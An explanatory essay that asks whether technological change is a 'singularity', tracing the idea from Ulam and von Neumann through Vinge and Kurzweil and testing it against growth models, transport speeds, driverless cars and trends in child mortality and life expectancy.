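# Is Technological Change a Singularity in the Conditions of Human Life?

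## What does it mean to call technological change a singularity?

A technological singularity is a point, or on some accounts a period, at which technology changes so fast that human life as we know it cannot go on. Writers took the word from mathematics and the physics of black holes, and since the 1950s they have used it for very different claims. Some mean that growth becomes infinite on a definite date. Others mean that nobody can foresee what comes afterward, that machines overtake human intelligence, or just that ordinary life changes permanently. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest, so whether the word fits the modern world depends on which claim is meant.

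### Von Neumann's conversation

The usual starting point is a single sentence in a memoir of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. Stanislaw Ulam, a fellow mathematician and a friend of 25 years, wrote the memoir after von Neumann died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". He wrote that these changes had "the appearance" of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam gave no date and did not quote von Neumann's own words.

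Ulam's sentence about the singularity does not mention thinking machines. It comes right after von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose their present curiosity about science, and both remarks concern how people in general live and what they care about.

"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. It is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, however small the neighbourhood, rather than simply growing large. Ulam may have meant only "a fundamental one", but on the next page he likened von Neumann's way of forecasting from ancient history to "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is first known, and it cannot continue along a path that runs into a singularity. If Ulam had the technical sense in mind, his remark is about forecasting as much as about speed.

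Von Neumann's own published writing suggests the same. "Technological evolution is still accelerating," wrote von Neumann (1955) in *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for *Fortune* magazine, and he expected a crisis to build up between then and 1980. He thought the cause was geographic. Since the mid-eighteenth century, industry had been able to spread over more land and into larger political units, but now the earth was running out of room, most dangerously in war. A fuller text, which a blogger annotated in Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), lists the technologies at issue as free energy, automation, better communications and control of the climate. The passage on automation covers industrial control, accounting and planning by vacuum-tube machines, and does not discuss machines cleverer than their makers.

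He argued that faster technology had made most processes larger rather than much shorter, because human reaction times and habits set their pace. People were carrying out larger operations over more of the earth in the same time.

### Superhuman intelligence becomes the cause

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, argued that human reaction times stop limiting the pace of change once something other than a human does the thinking. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and wrote it up for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the *Omni* piece as his first attempt at the subject in print. Once people create intelligences greater than their own, Vinge wrote, history reaches a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black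 hole". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the passage in its entry *Singularity*. Vinge was partly complaining as a novelist, because anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Vinge gave a fuller statement ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defined the event as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". It named four routes to that point: computers that become awake and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do the same, interfaces so close that their users count as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge argued by analogy. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments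 in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such experiments faster still would open a similar gap between itself and humans. It could also design its own successor, beginning a loop that the statistician I. J. Good had called an intelligence explosion in 1965.

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence in full but thought von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress". For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In a 2001 interview remark, also recorded in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he acknowledged that he and von Neumann both had an unknowable situation in mind, though they differed over what would bring it about.

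Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, gave the other definition that later writers most often use, in the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, available as The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005). He describes the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with so deep an impact, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed", from business models to death. Vinge's singularity is a point rather than a period. Kurzweil defines his by what happens to people, which puts him closer to Ulam than Vinge is, and he gives the cause, a merger of human and machine intelligence, a few pages later. Yet when he quotes Ulam's sentence, he replaces the words about "the mode of human life" with an ellipsis and presents the rest as von Neumann's own statement. Readers who know the sentence only from Kurzweil's book would think von Neumann was talking only about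 technology.

In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), Amnon Eden of the Sapience Project, a London think tank, concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the mid-21st century contains acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He also held that the word comes from black holes and not from mathematics. That is right for Vinge but hard to reconcile with Ulam, who used the mathematical term about a decade before physicists took up the phrase "black hole". If superintelligence is part of the meaning, nothing that has happened so far can count as a singularity, however much it changed people's lives, whereas Ulam's sentence leaves open the possibility of a past singularity.

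### Infinity, horizon, break

The word "singularity" has three senses here. In the mathematical sense, a singularity is a point in time at which a formula for some quantity goes to infinity, so that the formula stops describing the world. Kurzweil's chapter gives a simple example, y = 1/x. As x shrinks towards zero, y grows past every finite number, and at zero it has no value. In the horizon sense, a singularity is a point beyond which people living before it cannot usefully predict events. In the break sense, it is a change after which the conditions of life differ fundamentally and do not go back. Conditions of life here means how long and how healthily people live, what they eat, how they work, travel and communicate, and how much free time they have.

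Any of the three can hold without the other two. A coin spun on a table rattles faster and faster as it settles, and in the usual idealised equations the frequency of the rattle reaches infinity at a definite instant. This is a mathematical singularity with no horizon and no break, because the coin just ends up lying flat, as everyone expected. The weather has a horizon alone. Nobody can usefully forecast whether it will rain in a given town five weeks from today, but no quantity is heading for infinity and that day will be much like this one. The arrival of electricity in farming districts was a break alone. It changed life there for good, but families could see what was coming by visiting the nearest town, and the number of connected households could not rise above the total number of households.

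The writers fit these senses fairly well. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a "strong" singularity, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time, from a "weak" one, in which it only exceeds the human level. The strong version matches the mathematical sense, but the weak one matches none of the three until someone shows what follows from it. Vinge mainly uses the horizon sense. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said he chose the name because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Kurzweil uses the break sense and rejects the mathematical one. He writes that growth rates stay finite and seem to tear history apart only to people without enhanced minds. The horizon sense doesn't fit his view well either, since he describes the world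 afterwards in some detail.

The comparison with black holes has caused confusion because a black hole's edge, the event horizon, stands for two ideas. Nobody outside can see in, and nothing inside can get out. Elon Musk said in February 2025 that "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) traces both remarks to Vinge's metaphor and describes the horizon as a point of no return. On that reading, they are claims about a break, whereas Vinge's original point was that nobody could see through the horizon.

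### Three ways to grow

The mathematical sense depends on how a quantity grows, and people often call any steep curve exponential. Exponential growth proper follows

dx/dt = ax,

where x is the quantity and a is a constant. Each year adds the same percentage of what is already there. The solution is x = x₀e^(at), and the quantity doubles every (ln 2)/a years, which is about 23 years at 3 percent. Kurzweil tells of a lake owner whose lily pads double every few days. With less than 1 percent of the water covered he goes on holiday, and seven doublings later, a factor of 128, the lake is full and his fish are dead. The percentage rate never changed while he was away. Kurzweil also writes of a "knee of the curve" at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, but the curve has no such special date: redraw it with a taller vertical scale and the knee moves to the right. At every date, however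 late, x is finite.

Hyperbolic growth follows

dx/dt = ax².

The percentage rate is now ax, so it rises as x rises. The solution is

x = 1/(a(T − t)),

where T is a date that the starting size and the constant a determine between them. Going from x to 2x takes 1/(2ax) years, which is exactly half of the time left before T. Every doubling therefore uses up half of what remains, and there is room for endlessly many of them before T arrives.

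Suppose 100 million people are alive at the start of the first century, and the population takes 1,000 years to double, then 500, then 250, and so on. It reaches 200 million in the year 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750 and 1.6 billion in 1875. None of these figures looks absurd, but the doubling times add up to only 2,000 years, so the population passes every finite number before the year 2000. A smooth curve through these points gives 20 billion people for 1990 and 200 billion for 1999. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two millennia of real population figures, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the world's population was still finite a month before that date.

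An S-curve starts like an exponential and then meets a limit. The standard formula is the logistic equation,

dx/dt = ax(1 − x/K),

where K is the ceiling. While x is small next to K the bracket is close to 1 and hardly matters. The yearly gain is largest when x reaches half of K, the curve's turning point or inflection, and after that it shrinks towards nothing.

Here are all three, each starting from 100 million people with the same first doubling. The S-curve has a ceiling of 1 billion.

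| Population doubles from | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 million | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 200 to 400 million | 1,000 years | 500 years | 1,210 years |
| 400 to 800 million | 1,000 years | 250 years | 2,210 years |
| 800 million to 1.6 billion | 1,000 years | 125 years | never |

After one doubling the columns are identical, and with real, noisy figures the exponential and the S-curve can stay hard to tell apart for much longer. A current dispute about AI shows the difficulty. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported that AI capabilities had grown exponentially since 2019, and put the turning point of any S-curve far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the turning point had already passed. They offered this as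 evidence that such forecasts are fragile and made no firm forecast of their own, which seems right, since any estimate of a ceiling is a guess until growth comes near it.

Hyperbolic growth equations reach infinity at a finite date, T, but nothing physical becomes infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects an actual infinity. Modellers typically expect their equation to stop matching reality some time before T, much as physicists treat a singularity in a theory as a sign of where the theory fails. The model can still be useful if it fits a long stretch of the growth better than an equally simple rival. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, similarly argues that friction and limits usually bend such growth into an S-curve well before T. It adds that people now use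 "Singularity" for any rapid take-off of AI, including kinds with no mathematical singularity.

Ord also found that the usual scheme leaves out growth that outruns every exponential but does not become infinite at any finite date. His example is dA/dt = A log(A), in which the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially. Its doubling times shrink roughly in the pattern 1,000, 500, 333, 250, 200, and the sum of such a series grows without limit, whereas 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and so on adds up to 2,000. Shrinking doubling times therefore show that a mathematical singularity lies ahead only if they shrink quickly enough. Kurzweil's claim that the exponent in information technology's growth is itself growing exponentially fits Ord's category, and it is consistent with his insistence that nothing becomes infinite.

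### Four tests

In the mathematical sense, technological change cannot be a singularity, because no population, income or machine will ever be infinite. Ulam's sentence was about the mode of human life, where people can check for a singularity using four tests: acceleration, breadth, break and unpredictability. Acceleration and break correspond to two of Eden's three ingredients. The third, superintelligence, is not a test because it is a proposed cause, and requiring it would rule out a past singularity in advance.

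Acceleration requires the rate of change to rise. For things that compound, such as output or computing power, doubling times must get shorter. Steady exponential growth, like that of a savings account at fixed interest, fails this test even though each decade adds more than the last. For things counted in plain units, such as years of life or kilometres per hour, each generation must gain more than the one before. A single burst of rising gains is weak evidence, because every S-curve has rising gains in its first half. Vinge wrote that if the singularity did not happen, hardware performance curves would level off in the early 2000s, and the result would be a golden age and also an end of progress.

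Even with good data, it takes time to tell whether technological change is accelerating. Li and colleagues calculated how many successive improvements an ideal observer must see to distinguish a steady pace from an accelerating one. If each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next by 1 percent, and the observer accepts a 5 percent chance of error, the answer is about 69, by which point the pace has already doubled. This observer knows the starting pace, knows how large any speed-up would be, and sees every improvement as it happens. Historians and statisticians have none of these advantages, so failing to detect acceleration over a short period is only weak evidence that there was none.

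The breadth criterion is met if most areas of life change for most people. Evidence for this would be changes in health, food, work, travel, communication and free time together, in ordinary households across most of the world. Spectacular progress in one field while the others stand still does not meet the criterion, and neither does a technology that stays with its first users. Diffusion, the spread from first use to ordinary use, is therefore as important as invention. Vinge's glut of unabsorbed riches would fail for lack of diffusion.

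A break means that old ways of living end. The strongest evidence is a practice that once filled most people's days, has nearly vanished, and shows no sign of returning in hard times. New things added to old ones are much weaker evidence, because a household may own a dozen devices its grandparents didn't have and still keep the same hours of work, sleep and housework. Vinge's expectation that automation would move into higher and higher-level jobs is a prediction of a break, which we can test against employment records.

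Unpredictability can be tested against old forecasts, but the test is too easy to pass if any failed forecast counts. Von Neumann thought that technological change always upsets first guesses. In a 1955 essay, excerpted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, he wrote that even smaller changes than those then in prospect transform political and social relations in ways nobody can work out beforehand. If ordinary progress defeats forecasters, a few embarrassing predictions are not evidence of a singularity. To pass the test, forecasts must be worse than they used to be, even when well-informed people made them shortly before the event. The kind of error also matters, because a forecaster who named the right invention but missed its date by twenty years still foresaw something of what was coming, while one who never imagined the invention did not.

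## Has transport kept getting faster?

Ordinary travel got faster for about 130 years, until around 1960, and has barely sped up since. Speed is the easiest condition of life to measure, so transport is a good place to apply the acceleration test.

### From horses to jets

For most of history people relied on muscle and wind to travel. *Speed*, a 2025 book by the scientist Vaclav Smil, gives a range on land from under 4 km/h for loaded mountain porters to just above 40 km/h for a galloping horse, which tires after a few kilometres. The fastest sailing ships became four or five times faster between 1500 and 1850, but even the clippers averaged no more than about 25 km/h over a whole voyage.

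Coaches were slower than a galloping horse. Four fit horses could pull a coach at 8 to 10 miles an hour (13 to 16 km/h) on a good road, but only if the driver changed them every hour or so. *Faster Than Life*, a book chapter on how people's tools change them, gives travel times of up to two days for the 60 miles from London to Oxford and up to two weeks from London to Edinburgh. In the United States, hauling a ton of goods 30 miles overland cost as much as shipping it 3,000 miles across the Atlantic.

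When the railway between Liverpool and Manchester opened in 1830, its trains ran at about 17 miles an hour (27 km/h). The 36 stagecoaches a day that had worked the route disappeared within a few years, along with the inns that depended on them. The change was abrupt but local. Demand for horses in British cities peaked only in 1901, when motor vehicles began to take over. Railway promoters had expected horses to disappear much sooner, but trains filled the cities with people who needed a cab from the station. In 1844 the American diarist Philip Hone, whom The Engines of Our Ingenuity quotes, expected balloons to reach London "between sun and sun". His journey time was about right, although it was aeroplanes that achieved it.

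Trains touched 100 km/h before 1850. An electric car did so in 1899, and petrol cars followed in 1902, 17 years after Karl Benz built his first three-wheeler. The Wright brothers' longest flight on 17 December 1903 covered 260 metres in 59 seconds, about 16 km/h, and 55 years later the Boeing 707 was crossing the Atlantic at close to 900 km/h. So a person exactly as old as the aeroplane could celebrate a 55th birthday by taking a jet to New York. A person who turns 55 in 2026 is younger than the Boeing 747 and still crosses at the speed of a 707. (The philosopher Alfred Nordmann has compared generations in this way across the whole of life.)

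Atlantic crossing times are the best documented, because shipping lines competed to cross fastest. These times come mostly from *Crossing the Atlantic* (2018), an IEEE Spectrum column by Smil.

| Vehicle | Crossing time | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Sailing ship, westbound | about 42 days | |
| *Great Western*, 1838 | 15.5 days | 26.5 days shorter |
| *Europa*, 1848 | 9.0 days | 6.5 days shorter |
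| *Lusitania*, 1908 | 4.8 days | 4.1 days shorter |
| *United States*, 1952 | 3.4 days | 1.4 days shorter |
| Piston-engine airliner | 14 hours or more | up to 2.9 days shorter |
| Boeing 707, 1958 | under 8 hours | 6 hours or more shorter |
| Concorde, 1977 | 3.5 hours | about 4.5 hours shorter |
| Boeing 787, 2018 | 7.5 hours | 4 hours longer |

Doubling a vehicle's speed halves the travel time, so each doubling saves half as many hours as the last. Jets cut about 75 hours from the fastest liner's Atlantic crossing, but even an instant crossing would save today's passengers only another 7.5 hours.

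In *Moore's Curse*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Smil compares the big liners of 1900, which crossed the ocean at about 35 km/h, with the Boeing 707, which flew at 885 km/h when it entered service in 1958. He calculates that the speed of travel between continents rose by an average of 5.6 percent a year over those 58 years, compounded continuously. Since then it has stayed essentially constant, and the Boeing 787 cruises only a few percent faster than the 707. If the earlier growth had continued until 2026, speed would have increased another 44-fold. Airliners would now fly at roughly 39,000 km/h and take under nine minutes from London to New York. That is almost fast enough to escape the Earth's gravity, so the pilot would have to keep pushing the aircraft downward to stop it climbing into space.

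The 5.6 percent is an average over a few large jumps. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* lists seven records that were each more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. Concorde set one of them, after 15 years for which the paper lists no new record. The long rise therefore depended on people inventing a new kind of vehicle every few decades.

### Why each kind of vehicle stopped speeding up

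The speed of each kind of transport followed an S-curve. According to *Development of Operational Speed for Major Transport Modes, 1750-2020*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, speed climbs while engineers solve the main technical problems and builders extend the network, then levels off until the vehicle becomes obsolete or a new technology sets off another rise. Once speed levels off, operators focus on cutting fuel and running costs, which brings in more customers. Steamships fit this pattern well, with crossing times falling by more than 5 percent a year between 1838 and 1848 but by less than 1 percent a year between 1908 and 1952.

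The limit on speed comes mostly from drag. Air resistance on a car or train grows with the square of its speed, so going twice as fast takes four times the energy per kilometre to push through the air, and eight times the engine power. Aeroplanes avoid much of this by flying high, where the air is thin, but near the speed of sound (Mach 1, about 1,060 km/h at cruising height) shock waves form over the wings and drag rises sharply. Airliners cruise just below that point, at about Mach 0.85. Concorde flew at Mach 2 and got about seven units of lift for each unit of drag, against about 17 for a 747, so it needed more than twice the thrust per tonne to stay in the air.

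Concorde then lost most of its routes because of noise. A supersonic aircraft trails a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom, so the United States and much of Europe would not let Concorde fly at full speed over land. According to Blick's *Concorde-Erbe* (2026), that left little except the routes from Paris and London to New York, and production ended in 1979 after 16 aircraft. The airlines retired the last of them in 2003.

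Legal limits keep road traffic slower than cars can go. Many modern cars can go well above 130 km/h, but few countries let drivers do so, even on motorways.

### What travellers experience

The highest speed anyone has reached is a poor guide to ordinary travel. The human record was about 25 miles an hour for most of history, about 100 by 1900, and roughly 25,000 when the three-man crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon in 1969. These figures come from the anthropologist David Graeber, as quoted by the blog Observational Epidemiology (2013). The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine had drawn a speed curve from similar records in 1961. The Apollo speed is about 40,000 kilometres an hour, almost exactly what Smil's trend would give airline passengers in 2026, but no commercial service has reached it in the 57 years since the flight.

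Daily life has changed less than one might expect from the speeds. People spend about an hour a day travelling, and Ingenia's *What Price Speed* reports that this has stayed constant as societies grew richer. An hour covers about 5 km on foot and perhaps 40 km by car. Faster vehicles have mostly let people travel greater distances, allowing homes further from work, bigger cities and holidays abroad, without giving them more free time. Travel has recently slowed in some places. Thunder Said Energy's *History of Travel Speeds*, a consultancy's dataset with detailed figures for Britain, shows that average travel speeds have fallen 6 to 7 percent since 2000.

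Air travellers also lose time on the ground. If reaching the airport, clearing security, boarding and leaving the destination airport take four hours in all, a 500 km trip with one hour in the air takes five hours, or 100 km/h from door to door. An aircraft twice as fast would save 30 minutes. Ground time here is a bottleneck, a slow-improving task that limits the gain from fast improvement elsewhere. Between London and New York, the same doubling would save nearly four hours out of eleven and a half, which is why supersonic projects focus on ocean routes.

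### Cheaper, safer and more common

While speeds stood still, air travel grew. Airlines carried 310 million passengers in 1970 and nearly 4.5 billion in 2019, according to the World Bank, an increase of about 5.6 percent a year. Lower fares caused much of this growth. After inflation, US domestic fares have fallen by roughly 40 percent since the government stopped setting them in 1978. But the passenger totals count boardings, and frequent flyers account for many of them. Stefan Gössling and Andreas Humpe estimated in 2020 that only about 11 percent of the world's people flew in 2018.

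In freight, the shipping container cut costs without raising speed. Loading loose cargo by hand cost $5.86 a ton in 1956, and the first modern container ship, the *Ideal X*, cut that to about 16 cents, according to figures popularized by the historian Marc Levinson. The fastest container ships, from the early 1970s, could reach 33 knots (61 km/h). Today's much larger ships usually sail at about half that speed to save fuel.

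Roads also became safer per kilometre. The US death rate fell from about 24 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921 to about 1.3 in recent years. Worldwide, the World Health Organization counted 1.19 million road deaths in 2021, about nine in ten of them in low- and middle-income countries, where cars arrived later and often before safe roads. China became the largest car market only in 2009, and fewer than one in ten Indian households had a car in the national survey of 2019 to 2021. Many families there have yet to get a car, as American families did before 1960, and when they do they will travel at roughly the same speeds.

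Smil's growth rates suggest that slow, steady gains of this kind are normal. New American cars went from 13.5 to 37 miles per gallon between 1973 and 2014, a gain of 2.5 percent a year. Corn yields rose 2 percent a year after 1950. The efficiency of indoor lighting rose 2.6 percent a year from 1881, and the efficiency of steam turbogenerators rose about 1.5 percent a year in the twentieth century. The energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell 1.7 percent a year. The number of components on a microchip grew 46 percent a year, doubling about every 18 months, whereas doubling at 2 percent a year takes 35 years. Smil's title refers to the mistake of expecting other technologies to improve as fast as chips. His list leans towards old technologies near their physical limits, and he grants that solar cells and LEDs have shared in the chip's progress. He also included self-driving electric cars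 among the technologies that enthusiasts promised too readily, and those are now on the road.

### Driverless cars

Electric cars passed 17 million sales in 2024, more than a fifth of all new cars, according to the International Energy Agency. They are quieter and often cheaper to run, but are subject to the same speed limits. Driverless taxis are a bigger change. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (2026). By spring 2026 it was giving more than 500,000 a week in 11 American cities, Alphabet's chief executive Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q1 2026 earnings call*. The number of weekly rides had doubled about every seven months. Waymo has published no higher number since, but FutureSearch (2026) found that its driverless cars went from about 3.9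 million miles a week in the second quarter to 6 million by late November. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, 杨 (2026) reported in *百度Q3财报*.

Waymo is spreading quickly, but it accounts for about one in ten thousand of the more than 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. Any S-curve starts with fast growth from a small base.

The safety evidence is strong for city streets. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with serious injury or death, the reduction is 95 percent, or about 3 crashes instead of about 58. These are the company's own calculations, though they use crash reports that the federal government requires. The Insurance Institute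 for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did a separate count over about 50 million earlier miles. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) included only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and found 68 percent fewer of them and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco. Waymo's American competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

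Deaths alone are still too rare to compare. At the national average, human drivers would cause only three or four over 271 million miles.

Driverless cars do worst where speeds are highest. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after they repeatedly drove into construction zones, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports, and the company then suspended freeway driving in its other cities. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins explained that a remote human can help when a car can't handle a situation, but the communication delay matters at 70 miles an hour. For now, driverless taxis are therefore often slower than human-driven ones on long trips.

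Self-driving cars could improve the conditions of life mainly by freeing time. Someone who spends an hour a day at the wheel could read or sleep instead, which no increase in speed has made possible. But Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Empty cars add to the traffic that slows everyone. Freight may gain more. American rules limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving per shift, so a driverless truck could cover nearly twice the distance in a day without exceeding any speed limit. Aurora, a developer of such trucks, plans to have 30,000 on American highways by 2030, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). It planned to add only 200 by the end of 2026.

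### Supersonic airliners and rockets

Supersonic flight is the only project close to service that would raise ordinary cruising speed. The US aviation regulator proposed noise standards for supersonic civil aircraft in June 2026, which Revell's *'Lightning speed'* (2026) describes as a step towards lifting the old ban on such flights over land. Antena 3's *Supersonicul „silențios” al NASA traversează pentru prima dată SUA* (2026) reports that NASA's experimental X-59, whose shape softens the boom to a thump, first broke the sound barrier that month. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, ran the core of its own engine for the first time on 21 November. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) reports that the company's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7 for about the price of a business-class seat. Overture would be slower than Concorde,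 a 1970s aircraft that cruised at Mach 2.02. The company expects it to fly at Mach 1.3 at most over land, where it must avoid a sonic boom.

Boom hopes to start service around 2030, but outside observers expect it later. Madsen Pirie guesses the early to mid 2030s in the Adam Smith Institute's *Supersonic again*. Boom's founder, Blake Scholl, has the far larger goal of flying people "anywhere in the world in four hours for 100 bucks". Smil calculated that this would require Mach 4.7, nearly 50 percent faster than the fastest military aircraft ever built.

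Rockets already go faster than that, and they have become much cheaper to use. SpaceX first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in December 2015 and reused one in 2017. But a satellite in low orbit has to travel at about 28,000 km/h, as Yuri Gagarin did in 1961, so reusing rockets makes that speed cheaper without increasing it. In 2017 SpaceX also proposed carrying passengers between distant cities by rocket in under an hour. Such a service would put public travel back near the old curve, if the company could make rockets about as safe as airliners. The launch pads would have to be well offshore because of the noise, so passengers would spend longer on the boat than in flight.

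## Has progress in medicine and length of life sped up?

Length of life is still rising, unlike the speed of ordinary travel. But in the places where people live longest, it rose in a straight line for about 160 years and has lately risen more slowly. The largest single gain came from child deaths nearly disappearing, a gain that can't be repeated.

### Child deaths

For most of history, about half of all children died before they grew up, according to estimates in Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019). Skeletons from southern Peru and Iron Age Mallorca both suggest a rate of about half, and studies of hunter-gatherers average 49 percent. Sweden, which founded a statistical office in 1749, lost 40 percent of its children before the age of 15 between 1750 and 1780. The true rates were probably higher, because small bones decay quickly and clerks often left dead babies out of the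 registers. Birth rates are separate evidence of high child mortality. Couples commonly had five or more children while the population barely grew, so a large share of the children must have died before having any of their own.

In 1950 one child in four worldwide still died in childhood, and today about 4 percent do. The rate is 0.3 percent in several rich countries and 15 percent in Niger, the highest of any country. It has fallen in every country, and Our World in Data notes that Africa's average in 2018 was below Europe's in 1950.

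The causes of longer life took effect at different times. In England and Wales, about 15 of every 100 babies died in their first year in 1900, and about 3 in 1950. Most of that fall came before penicillin, which reached civilians only in the mid-1940s. The British physician Thomas McKeown credited better food and living standards. Researchers have since rejected the strong form of his thesis, although *A set of indicators for decomposing the secular increase of life expectancy* treats the balance between living conditions and health care as unsettled. Clean water is the main rival explanation. Jersey City began chlorinating its supply in 1908. The economists David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated in 2005 that clean water explained about three-quarters of the fall in infant deaths in large American cities up to 1936, but Mark Anderson and two colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2022 and found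 a much smaller effect.

Poorer countries got most of these things at once, after 1950, and added vaccines on a scale that Europe never had while its own death rates were falling. The World Health Organization started its global immunisation programme in 1974, and fifty years later a team it led estimated that vaccines had since saved 154 million lives and accounted for 40 percent of the worldwide fall in infant deaths. In 1990 about 127 of every 1,000 children in India died before the age of five, and fewer than 30 do now.

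The decline in child mortality clearly passes the break test. A couple with six children in 1750 could expect two or three of them to die in childhood, while a couple with two children in the safest countries today has less than a 1 percent chance of losing either in childhood.

Progress in medicine and length of life has not sped up. The worldwide death rate for under-fives fell by 3.9 percent a year between 2000 and 2015 and by 1.5 percent a year since, according to UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026). About 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, most of them from causes that proven, low-cost measures can prevent, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026). The worldwide slowdown is therefore a failure to get existing measures to the children who need them. The worldwide rate has not yet reached a biological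 minimum, since dozens of countries have rates far below the average.

Child mortality in rich countries is already so low that reducing it further can add little to average length of life. Saving a child adds perhaps 70 years to one life, so cutting child mortality from 50 to 4 percent adds about 32 years to the average. Eliminating the remaining 4 percent would add less than 3 years. Where the rate is already 0.3 percent, eliminating it would add about three months.

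### A straight line from 1840

The usual measure is life expectancy at birth, the number of years a newborn would live on average if each age group's death rate stayed at this year's level. In 1800 no region of the world had a life expectancy above 40, and by 2021 the world average was just over 70, according to Our World in Data's *Life Expectancy*.

World averages mix countries at very different stages, so *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) tracks only the country where women lived longest in each year since 1840. This record life expectancy rose steadily by three months per year, from about 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan. Experts repeatedly proposed limits to life expectancy, which lasted five years on average, according to Our World in Data. In 1928, for example, the statistician Louis Dublin put the limit just under 65, which women in New Zealand had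 already passed.

The straight-line rise in life expectancy is an argument for optimism, but it shows no acceleration, because for 160 years each generation gained only about as much as the one before. The one clear acceleration came earlier, when life expectancy began to rise after staying roughly flat for millennia.

The French demographers Jacques Vallin and France Meslé doubted that life expectancy has even risen in a straight line. In *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* they split the record into segments and found that it rose faster during the fight against infectious disease than during the later fight against heart disease. This is to be expected, because until about 1950 most of the gains came from saving infants and young adults, and since then they have come mostly from older people, who have fewer years left to gain. Preventing a death at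 75 adds perhaps 12 years. Medicine may therefore have had to improve faster and faster just to keep life expectancy rising at a steady rate, which would support the case for acceleration in medicine but not in length of life.

Life expectancy at 65 did rise faster for a while in rich countries. According to the OECD, it rose by 0.9 years a decade for men and 1.1 for women before the mid-1990s, then by 1.6 and 1.4 until 2012. Since then it has risen by 0.9 and 0.8.

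### Are the gains running out?

In 1990, S. Jay Olshansky, a public-health researcher at the University of Illinois Chicago, predicted that gains in life expectancy would slow. He thought it highly unlikely that the average would ever exceed 85, because medicine had already made the biggest gains and the remaining obstacle was ageing itself. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* describes how he and three colleagues tested the idea 34 years later, using death rates from 1990 to 2019 for the eight longest-lived countries, Hong Kong and the United States. Gains had slowed everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, where the rise had started later. Even in Hong Kong, the team expected only 12.8 percent of girls and 4.4 percent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100.

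They also calculated that if life expectancy had kept rising at its twentieth-century pace, as earlier optimists expected, about 6 percent of Japanese women would live to 150.

University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* reports that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations has risen by an average of six and a half years since 1990. Over 29 years that is 2.2 years a decade, not far below Oeppen and Vaupel's 2.5, so the slowdown is less dramatic than the conclusion suggests. Some of the rise comes from South Korea catching up, and the slowing shows mainly in the later years. Hong Kong has also passed Olshansky's ceiling. Figures for 2025 from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare put life expectancy there at 83.27 years for men and 88.73 for women, an average of 86. But Hong Kong is a single city, and Japan is still at about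 84.3.

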